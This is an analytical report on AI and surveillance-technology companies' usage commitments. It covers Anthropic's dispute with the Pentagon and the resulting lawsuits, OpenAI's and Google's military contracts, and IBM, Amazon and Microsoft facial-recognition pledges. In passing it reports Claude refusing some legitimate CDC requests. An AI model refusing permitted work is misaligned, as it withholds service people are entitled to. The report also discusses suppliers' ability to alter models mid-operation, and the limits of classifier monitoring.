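The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

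Amodei justified the prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that legislators wrote existing law before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens, so a promise to obey the law would not fully protect them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

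At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both dangerous to national security and essential to it.

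Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The same week, the company loosened a different commitment when it published its rewritten safety framework.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. But on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

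Anthropic told the California court that if all these measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and related customers would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The total loss would be at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. More than 100 business customers raised concerns with the company, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. The forecasts are Anthropic's own, and the court suspended many of the measures on 26 March, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

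The refusal is the clearest example so far of a commitment "kept at a cost". The loss from keeping the promise, G in the first section's model, included both the contract and a potentially far larger punishment by the customer.

Anthropic's published policy did not force it to refuse either. A less determined management could have used the policy's exception for government customers and signed. Amodei gave his reasons for refusing in emails about Claude's reliability, which suggest that the refusal came more from the company's leaders than from the policy's wording. Anthropic may also have gained goodwill among staff and customers, though nobody has measured how much.

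### The case against limits set by suppliers

Hegseth argued that a supplier that sets conditions on the use of its product holds a veto over military operations. Under this view, the president and the officials he appoints decide how the armed forces act within the law, and a company's executives have no mandate to add rules. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief on the government's side, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty that arises when "a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses".

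Michael gave two examples of that uncertainty. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

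A commander who depends on a tool during an attack has good reason to want it to work without having to call the supplier. Anthropic conceded much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may limit two kinds of use if both sides know the limits in advance. If the Pentagon finds such limits intolerable, it can buy from another supplier, as Amodei had suggested. The Pentagon's interest in controlling its operations is a much weaker reason to ban contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

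The appeal to elected authority is also stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Voters can at least partly judge how a government conducts a war, but they may never learn that an agency has analysed their data. The content of surveillance law therefore matters a great deal, and Amodei complained that it had fallen behind.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and the case under each went to a different court. The first law, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under this law was illegal and blocked the wider bans.

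Lin based her order partly on how Claude works. Once the Pentagon has installed a model on its systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and cloud companies have tested it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism, and that Hegseth and Trump had retaliated against protected speech. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

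Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an armed conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

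Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no hostile motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The lack of a remote off switch was not decisive, because the Pentagon will need new versions and cannot use models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during important operations.

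The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to break completely with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later submitted its objections and Hegseth rejected them on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, pointing out that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", which suggest deliberate and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

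Her objection is strong because every developer trains its models to decline some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing. That description applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, the secretary could designate any developer, and in practice his decision might depend on whether the company is willing to sign the clause.

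Both rulings can stand because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, which matters for corporate promises in general. Lin concluded that Anthropic's negotiating position alone would not have brought on the punishment. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, and that its advocacy played no part. If Lin is right, a company could keep a similar limit with less severe consequences by refusing quietly, but this would not help if the majority is right.

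The sequence of events gives some support to each. Anthropic had held the same position for months before Hegseth threatened the company, and by then the dispute was in the newspapers. But Hegseth made the threat conditional on the contract term. If Anthropic had accepted the term by the deadline, he would presumably have left the company alone, even though Amodei had already published a long essay on AI and surveillance.

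On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the company received less procedural protection than groups the government accuses of foreign terrorism. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

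### What OpenAI's contract rules out

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, sets out three red lines. OpenAI's technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company also published the wording meant to secure these limits, and on 2 March it added further contract language.

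The published language looks weaker than the red lines. Most of its clauses would no longer bind the Pentagon if a change in law or policy permitted the conduct they restrict.

| Subject | Wording that determines its reach | Does the limit stand alone? |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols | No. The Pentagon sets its own requirements, and the clause names no protocol |
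| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control" | No. Where nothing requires human control, the clause has no effect |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Covers those that need human approval "under the same authorities" | No |
| Testing of autonomous systems | A Pentagon directive dated 25 January 2023 | Possibly, because of the date, but the clause concerns testing and assumes such systems may use AI |
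| Intelligence work | Handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and listed laws, orders and directives | No |
| Monitoring of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No |
| Domestic law enforcement | Barred except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it | No |
| Domestic surveillance (2 March) | No intentional use for it, including through data bought commercially | Largely, since it reaches purchases that the law may allow |
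| Intelligence agencies (2 March) | Agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement | Yes, though OpenAI published this as an assurance and not as contract text |

OpenAI's red line on weapons is absolute, but the contract clause meant to secure it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Anthropic had refused to accept the same arrangement. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. If a court agreed, the clauses on weapons and surveillance would be considerably stronger than they look.

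The published wording only partly supports that reading. It gives a full date only for the weapons directive. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' common names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. "Department policy" has no date. The contract may contain other language that settles the point, but OpenAI hasn't published any. Freezing the current rules would also preserve their gaps, including any cases in which current policy doesn't require human control.

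The amendment of 2 March closed one such gap. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the original text named only "private information", which left out location records, browsing histories and financial details that the government could buy from data brokers. Critics noticed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Michael to rework the contract. The new clause expressly covers "commercially acquired" information, but it forbids only "deliberate" tracking and leaves open what happens to information about Americans picked up in a search aimed at someone else. It also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as narrowing the ban to surveillance that is already illegal.

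Even so, this was the most substantial restriction in the published text, and OpenAI obtained it within three days of announcing the deal. Altman admitted that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The episode is modest evidence that publishing exact wording helps, because outsiders could identify what was missing and the company could add it. The Pentagon was probably more willing to compromise than usual because it had just publicly lost a supplier.

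Clauses that rely on Pentagon policy are also only as effective as the Pentagon's compliance with it. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department's Responsible AI Working Council had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny noted that by February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts it had authorised for responsible AI. OpenAI's contract refers to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but the council that should help establish them had been inactive for much of the preceding period.

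### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI says it relies on more than the wording. It runs the models only in the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices such as drones. Its "safety stack" includes classifiers, which are programs that screen the use of a model for forbidden activity. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI claims that these measures let it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. It could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

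OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had reduced their safeguards and relied on usage policies, and the court record broadly supports that for Claude Gov. Its monitoring software recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them and the software could not intervene. Anthropic therefore had almost no means of learning whether the Pentagon obeyed its precise prohibitions. OpenAI's prohibitions were looser, but by its own account it could monitor compliance.

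It is unclear how much OpenAI can detect. Restricting a model to the cloud makes it hard to use inside a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and pass them to weapons over a network. OpenAI could use a classifier to look for this, but it would need a rule for telling forbidden requests from permitted ones, and under the contract that distinction depends on whether Pentagon policy requires human control. Staff with security clearances may understand the context better than software, though secrecy rules would probably prevent them from telling the public about a violation. No outside auditor has reported on the system.

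The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic had no access to installed models, whereas OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over a safety stack it runs and updates. On paper, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to its contract term. This suggests that the term, or the public quarrel over it, mattered more to the Pentagon than the technical risk.

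A document released in September raised doubts about how free OpenAI is to set those safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of the contract labelled P00003 included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed their agreement to a version with that label on 6 February. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the executed contract did not contain it.

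The evidence conflicts on whether the signed contract contained the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. 凤凰网科技's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair, reports that a Pentagon spokesman later said no current contract with the company contained the phrase. That statement leaves open whether an earlier contract did.

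A customer can have innocent reasons for wanting fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. But a contractual duty to minimize refusals would conflict with OpenAI's claim that it alone decides what its safeguards block. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct unless the government releases the signed contract.

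### Google's agreement and the people who left

Google signed its "any lawful purpose" agreement for classified work in late April, two months after OpenAI. It has not published the contract, but press reports described terms with fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. The agreement partly addressed surveillance and weapons, but it used the phrase "should not", which critics regard as a non-binding statement of intent.

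The best inside account is *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, who was a research scientist there. It describes a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight. The proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while permitting uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body under Google's chief scientist would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed them by no more than ten days. If management overruled the body, the company's AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report.

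Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never gave Turner a decision. Google then signed the deal without announcing it internally, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. He had also joined more than 600 employees in a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified work. Nolan reported a higher count, roughly 1,000 signatures, for the staff protest. Turner left on 9 June.

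His account gives only one side of the story, and he concedes that the Pentagon would very likely have rejected his terms. But it does show that Google had a detailed counteroffer available before it signed, and could have tried it and lost only time.

Through March, Google's managers assured Turner that the leadership shared his concerns and would not sign such a deal. They also told staff that the military would get only API access, meaning that the military's software would send requests to Gemini without holding a copy of the model. The provider can ordinarily see such requests, but Turner suspects that for classified work Google would place servers inside a sealed government network, where the company could see nothing. His inference fits the general requirement to isolate classified systems.

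Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles" misdescribes the 2018 text, as the previous section explained. The April agreement also makes Google's remaining test, weighing benefits against risks, hard to apply. Google can't weigh a use it doesn't know about, and under an "any lawful purpose" contract on secret networks it may never learn what the uses are. It could weigh the contract as a whole, but that is a much cruder test than its principles imply.

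In Google's favour, it stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an internal ethics review, although its principles no longer banned weapons work. The review process can evidently still stop some projects. Reviewers can assess drone work in advance because its purpose is obvious, unlike that of a general licence to use Gemini.

#### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

In 2018 DeepMind also signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it too. The signatories promised not to take part in building, selling or using these weapons, and not to "support" others in doing so. Because the pledge belonged to an outside organisation, Google could not rewrite it as it could its own principles. The pledge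 also had no means of enforcement.

Turner argues that the signatories broke the pledge if they stayed and kept building Gemini for a military that wants autonomous weapons. He thinks they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or resign. A defender could answer that the contract merely fails to forbid autonomous weapons, and that selling a general-purpose model is not "support" for one particular use. The pledge does not define "support", and there is no public evidence that anyone has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon, so it is not possible to tell whether DeepMind kept the pledge.

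The Pentagon agreement is harder to reconcile with an older promise. According to Hassabis, the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind barred the use of any DeepMind technology for military or intelligence purposes. Gemini is a DeepMind product, and Google has now licensed it for military use. But the acquisition agreement is private, and the founders may have released Google from that term, so this too is not a proven breach.

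Dean had more influence than most. He and other Google and OpenAI employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity. Turner urged him over lunch to use his position to stop Google's deal, and believed Dean could have stopped it by threatening to resign. Dean left Google in August but has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

Others gave their reasons openly. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, resigned, saying management had "lost its moral compass". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She stopped work the day after the April agreement became public and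 used sick leave and holiday to stay away.

None of these departures changed the contract, whereas a larger protest in 2018 preceded Google's decision to let Project Maven lapse. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had withdrawn once before, and that its employees' support for Anthropic had added to their worry. Staff pressure may therefore have delayed the agreement, though it did not prevent it.

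### How far the comparison goes

The three companies faced the same demand under different conditions. Anthropic answered before anyone knew how severely the government would react. OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon urgently needed an alternative, which gave OpenAI more bargaining power. Google had two months to watch Anthropic's losses and lawsuits, and by April it too could have risked a designation by refusing. Google's weaker terms may reflect that threat as much as its attitude to its principles.

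Anthropic was the only one of the three companies whose military terms still contained two specific prohibitions, and the only one to refuse the demand. The specific contractual language may have strengthened its resolve. But OpenAI and Google had deleted their bans before the demand arrived, and it is just as possible that the same willingness to do military work led them both to delete the bans and to sign. Three companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

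The evidence is also uneven. Court proceedings made Anthropic's emails and finances public, OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and Google published none. The table gives each company's position on the demand.

| Company | Wording | Means of verification | Cost borne | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two specific prohibitions in the terms for military users, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Almost none. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude | Loss of Pentagon work, a government-wide ban that Lin blocked, and a second designation still in force. The company forecast losses of billions | Kept at a cost |
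| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with limits that mostly restate law or policy, and a firmer clause on domestic surveillance | Cloud-only use, classifiers and cleared staff, by the company's own account | Public criticism and a hurried renegotiation, but it gained the contract | Amended first, for the military ban deleted in 2024. Cannot be determined, for the red lines of 2026 |
| Google | "Any lawful purpose", with reported "should not" language | Unknown, and possibly none on classified networks | Staff protest and resignations, but it gained the contract | Amended first, for the 2018 principles. Cannot be determined, for the pledge on autonomous weapons |

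## Facial recognition and surveillance customers at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

In one week of June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to restrict facial recognition. These promises are easier to check than general AI principles because they concern a single technology, and Amazon and Microsoft also said they would turn away police. Outsiders have had more than six years to compare the promises with what the companies did. In 2025 Microsoft also had to apply its usage policy to an existing customer, an Israeli military intelligence unit that journalists accused of mass surveillance.

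Facial recognition software estimates how similar the faces in different images are. A border gate that compares a traveller with her passport photograph does one-to-one matching. Police who search a database for faces resembling an unknown suspect use one-to-many matching. Critics worry more about this second use because it checks everyone in the database.

### IBM and the words "general purpose"

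On 8 June 2020 IBM announced that it had "sunset its general purpose facial recognition and analysis software products" (*IBM takes a stand on race and bias*). Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or human rights violations. He did not promise to stop selling to the police, and IBM would keep supporting existing customers (ASIS International, *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*).

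Journalists often described IBM's pledge as broader than it was. Meyer (2020) quoted the narrow wording under the headline *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* described a pledge to stop selling facial recognition software to law enforcement. That article, published about two months after the pledge, reported that IBM would build a system for British police to search their databases, including for biometric matches.

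In September 2020 IBM described one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling and other abuses. On 28 June 2023 it signed a contract to build a one-to-many system for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. In its award notice, the Home Office (2023) divided the work into five stages. IBM would start with fingerprints, add face matching for immigration in the third stage, and finish with "Facial matching for law enforcement". The contract lasts five years, with options for three more.

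Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, asked IBM about the apparent contradiction. Imtiaz Mufti, a spokesman, replied that IBM "no longer offers general purpose facial recognition" and that the platform was not for mass surveillance. He said it would help police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, and that it could not take in video, which a system for picking faces out of a crowd would typically need.

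IBM's answer depends on what "general purpose" means. A platform built for one ministry falls outside the promise if the term means a product that any customer can buy and adapt, but it looks much closer to what IBM gave up if the term means a system with many uses. UKAuthority lists visas, asylum, passports, border control, bail, police vetting and the identification of victims among the platform's planned uses. IBM never published a definition that rules out either reading, so the contract counts as "reinterpreted". If Krishna had left out "general purpose" and written that IBM no longer offered facial recognition software, the same contract would have been a breach.

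IBM's wording rules out general-purpose facial recognition products but permits custom ones, which is an odd place to set the limit. Google's 2018 principles called for more caution with custom work than with the sale of general-purpose tools, since a supplier that builds a system for one customer knows a good deal about how it will be used.

IBM's promise about mass surveillance gives critics a stronger argument. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that one-to-many facial recognition is never compatible with human rights law. British courts have not made so broad a ruling. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's use of facial recognition had breached privacy rights and equality law, but the force later resumed using it.

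Mufti's description of the database is also incomplete. In the fourth stage, IBM is to add the collections of the passport office and the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens obtained the right to stay in Britain. Most people in those collections are not suspects. The Home Office does not say in its notice whether police will be able to search their photographs. If they can, "mass surveillance" becomes a more plausible description, even without video.

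IBM seems to have removed Krishna's letter from its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot, which checked archived copies. But Mufti still cited the 2020 commitment as current in 2023, so the case does not count as "amended first".

### Amazon's pause on police use

On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. It exempted groups that use the service to find missing children and trafficking victims, and hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. Advocacy groups called the pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

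Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, counted 102 words in Amazon's announcement of the pause. In *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (2020), he asked about details it left out: whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to the police or stop developing it, whether the pause applied to existing contracts, and whether it covered federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He had also spent nearly two years asking how Amazon made sure that police obeyed its terms.

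Congress passed no law on facial recognition within the year, so Amazon could have let police use its software again without breaking its word. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The extension is better evidence of commitment than the original announcement, which Amazon made at the height of the protests. However, campaigners had kept up some pressure, and resuming sales would have brought the criticism back.

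The moratorium is still in force. The 11 May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, apply it to use of the "face comparison feature" by "police departments in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use Rekognition to look for missing persons or to analyse images without comparing faces. The wording probably also doesn't cover an immigration agency that compares faces to enforce civil immigration law.

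It is less clear whether "police departments" includes federal investigators. The terms also set rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency", defined as a government body whose main job is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. For example, the agency must have a trained person review the evidence before it acts on a match, and it must publicly disclose its use of facial recognition. AWS links to an FBI statement as a model disclosure. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium already barred every such agency from comparing faces in criminal cases. But Amazon had been working on stricter terms for law enforcement before the moratorium, and it may have left them in place for when the moratorium ends.

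The question became practical when the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Neither the department nor Amazon would tell FedScoop whether the project involved facial recognition (*Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*). When Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered the FBI, Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure indicated that the FBI was "violating the moratorium in any way". That would be true either if the FBI was not comparing faces or if the moratorium did not apply to it.

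For ordinary police departments, "kept at a cost" fits best, though the cost was probably small and the verdict is based on the absence of reported violations. The outcome for the FBI cannot be determined.

In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud early in the Gaza war and had notified Amazon that it wanted to use Rekognition on them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises the allegations, which rest on leaked documents and military sources. The military declined to comment on its contracts. Even if the report is accurate, Amazon did not break its 2020 promise, because the moratorium does not cover armed forces.

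AWS answered that it had no "visibility" into the work customers run on its cloud. But Amazon told its shareholders in 2022 that it would suspend or cut off Rekognition customers if it determined that they were violating its terms. Without visibility into customers' work, Amazon will rarely discover violations unless somebody else reports them.

### Microsoft's ban until a national law

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made his promise on 11 June 2020. He said Microsoft had not been selling its facial recognition to law enforcement and had no plans to do so until there was a national law (Michigan Public, 2020), so the promise did not end any existing sales.

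The ban has no fixed end because it depends on a law, and it remains in place because Congress has not passed one. In September 2026, Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill against federal use of the technology (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). The bill would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric surveillance (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). Since the bill is aimed at federal agencies, it is doubtful whether passing it would meet Smith's condition for selling to local police.

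Smith did not say what the law would have to contain, so a permissive law could end Microsoft's ban as easily as a strict one, and Microsoft can lobby over the contents. Six years of deadlock have hidden this weakness. Still, Microsoft would find it embarrassing to lift the ban before a law passes, so its promise is somewhat harder to amend than one that lasts "until further notice".

By 2023 Microsoft's website prohibited use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US". The words "or for" extend the ban to contractors who run searches for a police department. The ban does not cover federal agencies or foreign police, although Smith had spoken of law enforcement in general. There is no public record of Microsoft turning down a police contract after making the promise, so the promise counts as "untested".

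### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold the Israeli defence ministry software, professional services, AI tools and space on Azure, its cloud platform. The ministry had to follow Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct, which forbid customers from using the technology to harm people or break the law, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*. Smith later said more specifically that Microsoft does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", and that it had applied this rule everywhere for more than two decades.

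Employees in the group No Azure for Apartheid protested the sales at company events in spring 2025, including Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration. Microsoft fired five people in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. The company also opened an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts.

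On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. *Microsoft says its Azure and AI tech hasn’t harmed people in Gaza* reported that, in the same statement, the company said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had failed to comply with its terms. Gizmodo pointed out that Microsoft had not named the outside firm involved in the review and could vouch only for what it was able to examine.

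On 6 August The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and analyse a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft announced a new review nine days later, this time with an outside law firm, and promised to publish the factual findings.

While the review was still under way, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry. These included cloud storage and AI services. Capacity (2025) reported that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account without opening the customer's files. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer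 privacy commitments".

Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry. According to Guardian extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the military had stored the recorded calls on Azure only until August, before the cut-off, and intelligence sources said it planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision therefore probably did not end the surveillance.

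This counts as "kept at a cost", though after a delay. The company acted against a military customer during a war because the customer appeared to have broken the company's rules, and few such cases are on the public record. The terms of Project Nimbus would make it much harder for Google and Amazon to do the same.

The two reviews also suggest that an external audit may need a precise allegation as well as access. In spring an outside firm had access to staff and documents and found no violation. By September Microsoft had found enough to act on, largely because the journalists had identified a unit, a type of data and a use. The spring review was mainly about whether the technology had helped to harm people, so a reviewer could easily miss an archive of phone calls.

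The effect of the staff protests is less clear. Microsoft had faced them for months without cutting anything off, and acted seven weeks after the article. But Smith announced the decision in a memo to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject, so the protests may have made the article harder to ignore.

| Case | Wording | Time limit | Who could see a breach | Revenue at stake | Outcome |
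|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No "general purpose" facial recognition, and opposition to mass surveillance | None | The contract is public. Only IBM and the Home Office see how the platform works in use | £54.7 million over five years | Reinterpreted |
| Amazon | No face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations | One year, then until further notice | The police, and Amazon if someone alerts it | Undisclosed | Kept at a cost for police departments. Cannot be determined for the FBI |
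| Microsoft, US police | No use by or for state or local police | Until a national law | The police, their contractors and possibly Microsoft | No existing sales in 2020, by Smith's account | Untested |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | No harmful or unlawful use, and no mass surveillance of civilians | None | The unit, and Microsoft only after journalists reported it | Undisclosed | Kept at a cost, after a delay |

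### Whether the promises were cheap

The companies may have given up markets too small to matter, in which case their conduct predicts little about larger contracts. The available figures mostly support this for the American police. Microsoft had no sales to them. Amazon never disclosed how many police departments used Rekognition, and SiliconANGLE (2020) identified only two, in Florida and Oregon. Neither company has published an estimate of what it might have earned from the police since.

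The promises also did not cover the customers likely to spend the most. Microsoft's wording does not mention federal agencies, Amazon's is at best unclear about them, and neither company's police ban applies to foreign armed forces. Nimbus shows how large such contracts can be. The companies may have limited their bans this way to protect those sales, but the 2020 protests were about American police, and a company responding sincerely to them might have set the same limits.

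IBM's case fits the objection less well. The Home Office gave the corrected value of the contract as £54.7 million before tax, or about £11 million a year, which is very little for a company with annual sales in the tens of billions of dollars. If a low cost were enough to make a company keep a promise, IBM should have stayed away from facial matching for the police. The wording of its promise let IBM take the contract and still claim to have kept its word.

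The contract may have been worth more to IBM than its price, because a supplier that runs the central platform is well placed to win further work. Biometric Update put the cost of the Home Office's wider biometrics programme at more than £1.3 billion. IBM already had other business with the Home Office, which in 2024 gave it an unadvertised £6 million contract to maintain IBM software in its biometric systems (Contracts Finder, 2024). However, the Home Office received two bids for the matching platform, so if IBM had refused the work, it might only have gone to a competitor.

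Nobody has published what Unit 8200 paid Microsoft. If the unit had already moved its recordings, the lost fees may have been modest. The larger risk was that other governments would see Microsoft cut off a military customer after a newspaper report and wonder whether it might do the same to them. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic five months later shows how seriously a defence ministry can take that possibility.

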